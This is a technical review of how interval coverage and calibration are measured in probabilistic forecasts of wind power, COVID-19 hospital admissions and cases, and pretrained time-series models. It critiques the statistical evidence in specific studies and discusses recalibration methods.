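Quantile regression therefore scored slightly better, but nobody tested the difference of 0.01 for significance. The stronger finding is that both methods were unreliable at low predicted power. This matters more than the difference in score to a trader who needs the lower bound on calm days.

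### Five wind farms in 2012

Lin and colleagues took their definition of bias from the journal version of the Klim study, *Nonparametric probabilistic forecasts of wind power* (2007). They checked only the coverage of intervals, not each quantile as the Klim study did, so their results can't show whether misses fell equally often above and below the intervals.

The data came from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition and covered five wind farms in 2012. The study combined three models with different kinds of distribution:

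- Sparse Bayesian learning gives a normal distribution.
- Kernel density estimation builds a distribution of any shape from past cases with similar inputs.
- The third model gives a beta distribution, which stays between zero and full capacity.

The combined density is a weighted average of the three, with separate weights for each farm and lead time. Such an average tends to be wide, because its variance is the average variance of the components plus the variance of their means. If the components' intervals are too narrow, differences between their means therefore help to correct the coverage.

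The component models were trained on data from January to April (2,904 hours), and the weights were estimated from May data (744 hours). June (720 hours) was the test period. Forecasts reached up to 24 hours ahead.

The combined model had a mean absolute coverage bias of 1.01 points, and most of its biases were below 2 points. The components' biases were much larger and exceeded 8 points in places. Sparse Bayesian learning had the narrowest intervals at almost every nominal level but was unreliable. The combined model's intervals were of medium width, about 10% narrower than those of kernel density estimation.

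### The continuous ranked probability score

For an overall verdict, Lin and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates the whole predictive distribution at once. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and let H(x) be 0 for values of x below the actual outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The score is the area under their squared difference:

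CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 4 and 6 MW, and the outcome is 7 MW. Between 4 and 6 MW, F is 0.5 and H is 0, which contributes 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 MW. Between 6 and 7 MW, F is 1 and H is still 0, which contributes another 1 MW. The score is 1.5 MW, and lower is better. (The formula for H in Lin and colleagues has the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round.)

In *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026) note that the CRPS of a point forecast equals its absolute error, so a point forecast of 5 MW would have scored 2 MW in the example. The CRPS is also twice the average quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1. (Bruninx and colleagues omit the factor of two, which would give a point forecast half its absolute error.) The Klim scores therefore correspond to a CRPS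 of roughly 7% of capacity for both methods.

The CRPS is proper, but it responds weakly to errors in coverage. If outcomes are normally distributed and the stated standard deviation is 20% too small, the coverage bias of 80% intervals is −10.5 points, but the expected CRPS is only 1.1% worse than with the correct standard deviation.

In the June test, the combined model had a lower CRPS than all its components at every lead time except the first three, and its advantage grew with lead time. Lin and colleagues describe its scores as much smaller. Better point forecasts probably account for much of this advantage, because the CRPS responds so little to coverage. The combined model's mean absolute error was 13.3% of capacity, 3% to 8% lower than the components' errors.

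### How much the 2017 result shows

Lin and colleagues conclude that their results show the "significant superiority" of the combined model, but they report no significance test or margin of error. The margin for 80% intervals is 2.9 points for one farm and one lead time, assuming that hours are independent. Averaging over five farms reduces it, while dependence between hours and between farms increases it.

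The table gives rough margins for the five farms together at one lead time, and the mean absolute bias a perfectly reliable forecaster should expect over the nine levels from 10% to 90%. Each row assumes more dependence than the row above, except the last, which replaces the assumption about neighbouring hours.

| Assumption | Equivalent independent forecasts | 95% margin for 80% intervals (points) | Expected mean absolute bias of a reliable forecaster (points) |
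| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours and farms independent | 3,600 | ±1.3 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between farms | 1,636 | ±1.9 | 0.8 |
| Correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring hours | 409 | ±3.9 | 1.7 |
| Overlapping errors of 24-hour-ahead forecasts | 136 | ±6.7 | 2.9 |

Averaging over 24 lead times reduces these numbers somewhat, but much less than having 24 times as much data would, because every lead time covers the same 720 hours.

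A bias of more than 8 points is outside all of these margins, so at least some of the component models were probably unreliable in June. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because these are the largest of many biases. The combined model's 1.01 points are about what a perfectly reliable forecaster would get. This is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the model is reliable, and a second model with a mean absolute bias of 2 points might have been just as good.

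A more precise, outcome-by-outcome comparison would require the hourly records of hits and misses. A lower CRPS at 21 of 24 lead times is weaker evidence than it seems, because one unusual week in June could affect the scores at every lead time.

The average over five farms shows that the result doesn't come from a single site. But Lin and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged signed or absolute biases over farms and lead times, so biases at different farms may have cancelled out. Results for each farm would have been especially useful because the model's weights differ between farms.

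The comparison also favored the combined model, which could use May data to adjust its weights, while most of the components' parameters came from January to April. If the components were unreliable because conditions had changed by May, a simple recalibration on May data might have corrected much of their bias. A fairer test would have recalibrated each component on May data before comparing all the models in June.

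One month can show that a model trained from January to May still worked in June, but not how it performs in other seasons. The paper includes a chart of a December day on which the intervals contain the outcomes well, but December is outside the stated test period, and one day would prove little. *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) interprets a single month more cautiously. The 80% intervals from its three models covered about 74% of outcomes in January 2021, and the paper notes that this result has limited diagnostic value without many independent forecasts.

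So the combined model was probably better calibrated than its worst components in June 2012, and its point forecasts were somewhat more accurate. It is still unclear whether it would do better over a full year or against recalibrated components.

### What to report

Most of these doubts would disappear if the paper had given more detail. A report on a comparison of this kind should contain:

- the dates of the test period, the number of forecasts at each lead time, and the hours excluded, with the reasons
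- the data that each model used for fitting and recalibration
- for each farm and nominal level, the shares of outcomes below, inside and above the intervals
- margins of error that allow for dependence between hours and between farms
- coverage in a few groups chosen in advance, such as low, medium and high predicted power
- mean interval widths and a proper score, with a test of the differences in score
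- the method of averaging, including whether it takes absolute values before or after combining farms and lead times.

Exclusions matter because wind farms sometimes stop for reasons unrelated to the wind. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a live contest to forecast British wind and solar output. Negative electricity prices affected 37 hours of the 90-day competition, and on 23 March the Hornsea 1 wind farm shut down for seven hours, which no team had predicted. If all 37 hours changed from hits to misses, coverage would fall by 1.7 percentage points. Evaluators can reasonably keep or remove such hours, but they need to tell readers which they did.

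Publishing the forecasts also helps. Browell and colleagues released all the teams' submissions, so anyone can calculate the coverage, margins and scores that the original paper leaves out.

### Wind and solar comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often report coverage, but usually as a percentage next to the nominal level rather than as a bias. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to the two older studies, compared six forecasting methods at two British wind farms. The test periods lasted 11 months at Kelmarsh and more than nine months at Penmanshiel. The table shows the original 90% intervals for forecasts 24 hours ahead at Kelmarsh, with widths and interval scores as fractions of capacity. "High wind" means a forecast wind speed of at least 11 m/s.

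| Method | Coverage bias (points) | Mean width | Interval score | Coverage in high wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence (latest output) | −1 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 67% |
| ARIMA | +2 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 45% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | −7 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 81% |
| Bootstrap ensemble | −6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 73% |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model | 0 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Power curve with weather ensemble | +2 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 90% |

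The boosted trees had the largest coverage bias but tied for the best score. Persistence had almost no bias but the worst score, and its intervals were on average wider than the farm's whole range of output.

Somers then applied a conformal correction to all six methods. This brought ARIMA's overall coverage to exactly 90%, but its coverage in high wind was still only 53%. Using a separate correction for each range of forecast wind speed raised the high-wind coverage to 88% and made the intervals narrower on average. Across all six methods, the separate corrections reduced the energy that fell outside the intervals in high wind by more than 40% compared with the single correction.

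Somers also found that coverage was only about 55% when the weather model had forecast average wind but the wind turned out to be high. This finding is harder to interpret, because even an ideal forecaster would miss too often in hours selected for having stronger wind than forecast. The low coverage shows how much such weather errors affect the intervals, but it doesn't show that the intervals were badly calibrated.

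Bruninx and colleagues tested day-ahead forecasts for all nine Belgian offshore wind farms throughout 2024. They reported the CRPS for each farm and drew reliability curves for each farm and range of wind speed. Like the Klim study, they found calibration hardest at low predicted wind. Models that assumed a normal distribution did particularly badly there, sometimes giving intervals that included negative output.

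In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026) compared their method with six others at four sites, using forecasts of solar irradiance and wind speed. They report coverage, width and interval score by lead time, but the main results are averages over the sites, as in the 2017 study. For solar irradiance, the other methods' 95% intervals covered only 89.5% to 92.3% of outcomes. Gangwar and colleagues attribute this to the intervals' constant width, but constant-width conformal intervals should still have the right average coverage if the calibration and test cases are alike. The test used only daylight hours. If the calibration data included nights, when errors are tiny, the intervals could average 95% coverage by covering about 100% of outcomes at night and 90% by day. Testing only by day would then make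 the other methods look worse than they are.

Summary measures still vary widely. *IMPACT* (2026), on solar power, reports the mean absolute coverage error over four levels from 80% to 98%. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025), on electricity prices, also averages absolute coverage errors, but runs its significance tests on differences in CRPS. *CoCopula* (2026) plots coverage against width for three American grid regions at levels from 50% to 95%, so readers can compare widths at equal coverage. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) repeats the Klim study's advice to check each quantile.

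*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* sets a fixed tolerance: a well-calibrated model's coverage should be within 1 percentage point of nominal. But with six months of independent hourly forecasts, a perfectly reliable model's 80% intervals would fail this test about 10% of the time, and dependence between forecasts would make failures more common.

In the prize competition described by Browell and colleagues, teams submitted nine quantile forecasts for every half hour, and the organisers ranked them by average quantile score. The second-placed team's forecasts were consistently and substantially too high, but its score was only 4.5% worse than the winner's, and it had the best daytime score of all the teams. The organisers later used separate reliability diagrams for day and night to diagnose such errors.

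Practice has therefore improved since 2017. The best studies now use longer test periods, examine coverage in different conditions and rank models by a proper score. Margins of error for coverage are still easy to omit. Somers, for example, gives coverage to the nearest percentage point without them. Common standards may help. IEA Wind (2022), the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, includes a significance test for new developments in its recommended practice. Yan and Li (2025), in *Standardized Error Evaluation and Decoupling Method for Wind Power Forecasting*, report that the agency and the International Electrotechnical Commission are still working on standards for evaluating forecast errors.

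## Coverage of epidemic forecasts and pretrained time-series models

Forecasts for neighbouring wind farms tend to miss together because one weather front affects them all. Epidemic forecasts can also miss together, because a new virus variant or a lockdown can change the trend across a whole country at once, sometimes for weeks. Evaluations from the COVID-19 pandemic show that coverage can fall substantially under these conditions.

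### Hospital admissions in England, 2020–2021

Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, forecast daily admissions at up to 129 NHS Trusts, each of which runs a small group of hospitals. They made forecasts on 30 dates, one a week from October 2020 to April 2021, using three models:

- a time-series model that used only past admissions
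- a regression that also used the number of COVID-19 cases a week earlier
- a convolution model, which spread reported cases over the following days according to the usual delay before admission.

They also averaged the three models' quantile forecasts to form an ensemble. In forecasts 14 days ahead, its 50% intervals contained 46% of outcomes, a coverage bias of −4 percentage points, and its 90% intervals contained 76%, a bias of −14 points.

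These figures come from about 3,850 forecasts but only 30 dates. If hits at any two Trusts on the same date had a correlation of 0.3, the forecasts would give about as much information as 100 independent ones. The 95% margins of error would then be about 10 points for the 50% intervals and 6 points for the 90% intervals. By that standard, only the 90% intervals were clearly too narrow.

The ensemble still had the best score. Meakin and colleagues used the weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels with the absolute error of the median. For forecasts 14 days ahead, the ensemble scored 24% better than a baseline that projected no change from the latest level of admissions.

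The regression had the narrowest intervals and the worst coverage. Its forecasts more than seven days ahead depended on cases that nobody had reported yet, and it used the median of a case forecast as if it were certain. This can make intervals much too narrow. If the relationship between cases and admissions contributes an error of 10%, and the case forecast contributes an independent error of 20%, the total error is about 22%. An 80% interval that allows only for the 10% error contains 43% of outcomes if the errors are normally distributed.

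But the regression also had the worst coverage at shorter lead times, when it needed only cases already reported. Meakin and colleagues also suggest that the share of cases admitted to hospital, or the delay before admission, may have changed, which could explain this result.

Averaging quantiles may also have kept the ensemble's intervals too narrow. If one model's 80% interval is 20 to 40 admissions and another's is 50 to 70, the averaged interval is 35 to 55, which is no wider than either, even though the two don't overlap. Lin and colleagues' method for wind power averages the distributions instead, which would give an interval of about 23 to 67 if both distributions are normal.

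### COVID-19 cases in the United States, 2020–2021

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases in counties, states and the whole country, one to four weeks ahead. Twenty-four teams had submitted them to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

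Nearly all the teams' intervals were too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical scale, and some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23%. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale. It stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its coverage figures don't include the Delta and Omicron waves.

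Coverage was lowest as waves grew, when forecasts would have been most useful. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the 95% intervals of the Hub's own ensemble covered less than 50% of the observed values across the states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. In the last forecasts of cases that the CDC published, in December 2021, cases in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals at all four lead times.

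Errors in the growth rate compound, which makes longer forecasts harder. If a forecaster expects cases to grow by 10% a week but they grow by 40%, the outcome is 1.3 times her forecast after one week and 2.6 times after four.

Lopez and colleagues also grouped the forecasts by whether cases were rising, peaking, falling or at a low point in the week being forecast. Coverage was highest at the low points for nearly every team. Nobody knew the phase in advance, so even an ideal forecaster would miss more often in weeks when cases unexpectedly rose. But her 95% intervals would still miss only 5% of all outcomes in the long run. Their coverage could fall below 50% only in a group that made up less than 10% of her forecasts, and it would be above 95% in the rest. The teams' overall coverage was far below 95%, so not knowing the phase can't be the whole explanation for their misses.

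A simple baseline that predicted no change scored better than most teams while cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to the baseline's wider intervals. Forecasts of deaths had better coverage than forecasts of cases, probably because reported cases give early warning of deaths, while cases have no early signal that is as clear.

### Why coverage failed in many places at once

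Many of the models relied on recent trends continuing. The case forecasts in the English study assumed that transmission would not change, so they couldn't account for a lockdown. When Meakin and colleagues replaced the case forecasts in the convolution model with the true future cases, its 14-day score went from 9% worse than the baseline to 33% better. In the US study, only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

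When the trend changes everywhere, models that assume it will continue err in the same direction in every location. Averaging several of them helps little because they share the assumption. Lopez and colleagues also found that the US ensemble's performance relative to the baseline tended to be similar in neighbouring states.

Errors shared across places greatly reduce the amount of evidence in such an evaluation. In the extreme case where the intervals for all places hit or miss together, a perfectly reliable forecaster's 95% intervals would miss everywhere in about four of the 73 weeks in the US study. One week of misses in every state would therefore not show that the intervals were too narrow, even if 3,000 counties were added.

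Repeated misses one week ahead are stronger evidence because, reporting delays aside, an ideal forecaster's misses would not cluster at this lead time. Low coverage throughout the growth of a wave therefore suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly. But the US results for rising cases are much less certain than the total of 9.7 million forecasts would suggest, because they come mainly from three large waves.

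### Pretrained models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues tested five pretrained time-series models, which forecast new series without further fitting: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared these with two models they fitted to each dataset, ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. All the models forecast up to 64 steps ahead.

The table gives the probabilistic calibration error (the mean absolute quantile bias) and the mean coverage bias, both in percentage points.

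| Dataset | Calibration error: pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA | Coverage bias: pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews (hourly) | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 | −0.7 to +2.4 | +4.0 | +35.1 |
| Shopping (daily) | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 | −5.1 to +2.6 | +20.3 | +25.9 |
| Blood glucose (5 minutes) | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 | −3.4 to +5.0 | +17.2 | +28.0 |
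| Heart rate (1 second) | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 | −10.5 to +6.1 | +24.3 | +41.1 |
| Crime reports (daily) | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | −1.5 to +4.1 | +20.7 | +33.7 |
| Patents (monthly) | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 | −20.1 to −2.8 | −32.2 | −3.1 |

The pretrained models' calibration errors were near or below 5 points on every dataset except patents. Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had the largest errors of the five models on the shopping data, even though they had been trained on it.

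Adler and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are not systematically overconfident or underconfident. This is true of the five models as a group, but TiRex's intervals were slightly too wide on every dataset except patents, and YingLong's were too narrow on every dataset except reviews.

The comparison with ARIMA is doubtful. Adler and colleagues also tested the models on pure noise, where ARIMA should be almost perfect, but its intervals were about twice as wide as they should be. Doubling the standard deviation of a correct normal forecast would give a mean coverage bias of +25 points, and ARIMA's was +24. This suggests a mistake in how the study calculated ARIMA's quantiles. The pretrained models' results don't depend on those quantiles.

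For patents, a 64-step forecast covers more than five years. The test period ran from 2004 to 2014, long enough for only two such forecasts without overlap, and economic conditions probably affected many of the 83 series at the same time. The poor results may therefore reflect one or two unusual periods, much like the waves in the epidemic studies.

ARIMA's results on patents also show why coverage bias alone is not enough. Its mean coverage bias was only −3.1 points, but its quantile forecasts were off by an average of 24.7 points. Its forecasts may have been too high or too low overall, or its coverage errors may have cancelled out across levels or series.

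### Distribution shapes and long forecasts

All five models predict quantiles directly. To test whether this affects calibration, Adler and colleagues kept the main part of each model and trained new output layers for it. Layers that predicted quantiles, a Student's t distribution or a mixture of distributions had similar calibration errors. Layers that predicted a normal distribution consistently gave intervals that contained too many outcomes.

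One likely reason is that real outcomes often have a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. If outcomes follow a Laplace distribution, a normal forecast with the correct mean and standard deviation has 50% intervals that contain 61% of outcomes and 80% intervals that contain 84%.

Some models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. To go further, they treat their own forecasts as new observations and continue from there. Adler and colleagues tested this procedure on forecasts of 256 steps and found the opposite problem, with intervals that were consistently too narrow. With Moirai 2.0's method, which continues separately from each quantile forecast, coverage was often more than 15 percentage points too low when the model forecast only 16 or 32 steps at a time. Continuing from many randomly drawn paths worked better. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the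 whole period without this procedure, tended to be better calibrated.

### Results by lead time and predicted value

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, reports less favourable results. It evaluates 14 pretrained models on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. It reports both the pooled calibration error and errors broken down by lead time and predicted value.

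Two of its models, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, also appear in Adler and colleagues' study. The table compares their average errors in percentage points.

| Measure | Chronos-Bolt | TiRex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adler and colleagues, all six datasets | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Adler and colleagues, without patents | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| November 2026 study, pooled | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| November 2026 study, separate lead times | 8.0 | 8.0 |
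| November 2026 study, separate lead times and predicted values | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| November 2026 study, the same at the worst lead time | 18.4 | 18.0 |

The studies therefore report similar pooled errors. Adler and colleagues' average is slightly higher with patents included and lower without them. Most of the difference in their conclusions comes from the stricter measures and from different standards for good calibration. A pooled error of 5 points is not small, since it can correspond to a mean absolute coverage bias of about 11 points.

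In the table, separating predicted values adds about 4 points for both models, but the study estimates that roughly half of this is due to chance. The lead-time results are more reliable. The pooled error differed significantly from the error with separate lead times for 82% of the model–dataset pairs that the study could test. But this test assumes that different series are independent, which is unlikely when they cover the same epidemic or recession.

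Adler and colleagues' pooled error is a stricter measure than the one in the November 2026 study. They calculate the error for each series and then average, so errors in different series cannot cancel. The November 2026 study combines all the series in a dataset before taking absolute values.

In the Seattle traffic data discussed earlier, coverage at each lead time varied with the time of day. Adler and colleagues moved the start of each forecast by one, four or eight steps, so each lead time in their hourly data combined several times of day. Even at a single lead time, errors that depend on the time of day could therefore partly cancel in their data.

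The newer study's results are also less favourable because it includes models with much worse calibration. Sundial, which generates possible future paths, had a pooled error of 14.7 points, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Two versions of Chronos-T5, an older model related to Chronos-Bolt, had errors of about 10 points. Drawing 500 paths instead of 100 hardly changed these results, so they are not due to too few samples.

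Newer models were not always better calibrated. Chronos-2 had a pooled error of 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 for Chronos-Bolt. Calibration also worsened with forecast length, as in Adler and colleagues' study. On 21 datasets with forecasts of three lengths, the average pooled error rose from 5.6 points for the shortest forecasts to 9.7 for the longest, and the error with separate lead times rose from 7.3 to 14.4.

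Errors that depend on the predicted value can matter to users. When Chronos-T5-Small forecast heavy traffic in Seattle five minutes at a time, 29% of actual speeds were above its 0.9 quantile forecast, instead of 10%, so its forecasts understated the chance of faster traffic. Its average error over lead times was only 3.4 points because errors at higher predicted speeds partly cancelled this one.

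### Pooling many series

Developers of new models often report a single coverage figure for a whole benchmark. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) did this in *t0* for t0-alpha, a pretrained model released in September 2026. Over all forecast steps in 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, its 80% intervals contained 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 47.8%, shortfalls of 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points. Outcomes fell below the median forecast 50.0% of the time.

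These results are good but hard to interpret, because pooling gives the most weight to datasets with the most forecast steps. If 80% intervals contain 82% of 90,000 outcomes in one dataset and 62% of 10,000 in another, pooled coverage is exactly 80%, although neither dataset has 80% coverage and their average coverage is 72%.

Meyer and colleagues therefore also averaged over tasks, which gave 77.7% and 48.2%. The two methods agree closely for the intervals but differ slightly for the individual quantile forecasts. Averaged over tasks, the share of outcomes below the quantile forecast was too small by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points at every level from 0.2 upwards. Pooling hid most of this shortfall because the tasks with the largest shortfalls had few forecast steps.

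Averaging over tasks still lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The November 2026 study instead took absolute values separately for each dataset, so t0-alpha, with a bias of 2 points, is not necessarily better calibrated than a model with a pooled error of 5 points in that study. TiRex's 80% intervals, for example, had a bias of only −0.6 points on 12 tasks that Meyer and colleagues used to compare models, but an error of 5.0 points in the November 2026 study.

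The table gives average coverage on those 12 tasks. The last column is the CRPS on the whole benchmark relative to a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. Lower values are better.

| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 80% intervals | Relative CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t0-alpha | 51.3% | 79.8% | 0.494 |
| TiRex | 50.9% | 79.4% | 0.489 |
| Toto | 46.7% | 78.3% | 0.517 |
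| Chronos-2 | 43.9% | 74.4% | 0.485 |

Chronos-2 had the largest coverage bias and the best score, while t0-alpha had almost no bias at the 80% level but only the third-best score. The sign of the bias also depended on the choice of tasks, since t0-alpha's 50% intervals contained slightly too many outcomes on these 12 tasks but too few on all 97.

Good coverage at 80% also doesn't guarantee good coverage at higher levels. The released version of t0-alpha predicts no quantiles below 0.1 or above 0.9. If a user asks for the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, the software returns the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. The nominal 98% interval is therefore the same as the 80% interval and contains 78.4% of outcomes. Meyer and colleagues tested extending the distribution with exponential tails, which raised coverage to 96.8%.

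In *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026) introduced ApolloPFN, which adapts a pretrained model for tabular data to take account of the order of observations. They criticise an earlier adaptation, TabPFN-TS, because its 90% intervals can become very wide when they cover values from the distant past. Their example is one monthly series. The wide interval there shows that the forecast is not very informative, but one series can't show that TabPFN-TS covers too many outcomes in general. Its pooled error of 6.3 points in the November 2026 study doesn't settle the question either, because absolute errors don't show whether coverage was too high or too low.

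### Recalibrating pretrained models

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also tests whether users can correct these errors without retraining the models. For 42 of the datasets, it relabels the quantiles using the earliest 20% of forecasts and evaluates the result on the rest. The correction is the same for all lead times and predicted values. With isotonic regression, the average errors changed as follows:

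| Measure | Change after recalibration |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled error | −37% |
| Error with separate lead times | −19% |
| Error with separate lead times and predicted values | −15% |

With separate lead times, recalibration reduced the error for 62% of model–dataset pairs. The error fell most where it was originally largest. Pooled errors fell by 51% to 62% for Sundial, TimesFM and Chronos-T5, but by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. In one successful case, recalibration raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic from 77% to 91%.

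This correction, like any single correction, did little to reduce errors that depend on the predicted value. In the heavy-traffic example, that part of Chronos-T5-Small's error fell only from 4.0 to 3.8 points.

A correction can increase the error at quantile levels outside the range used to fit it. When the study fitted isotonic regression to levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and applied it to the 0.01 quantile, the error rose from 7.7 to 10.3 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced the error to 3.9 points. A user who needs extreme quantiles should therefore include them in the calibration data or use a method that can extrapolate.

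Splitting the forecasts at random instead of by time made recalibration look much better, because the correction could be fitted to forecasts made at about the same time as the test forecasts. The pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%, and 80% of pairs improved instead of 62%.

Some of this advantage may remain in the main results. In 11 of the 42 datasets, including one of COVID-19 deaths, each series has only one forecast period, so the study fitted the correction on 20% of the series and tested it on the others. If the series cover the same dates, this is like using forecast errors from ten US states during the Omicron wave to correct the forecasts for the other 40 in the same weeks. A forecaster at the time would not have known those errors yet. For epidemic forecasts, a fair test requires fitting the correction on earlier waves and evaluating it on a later one.
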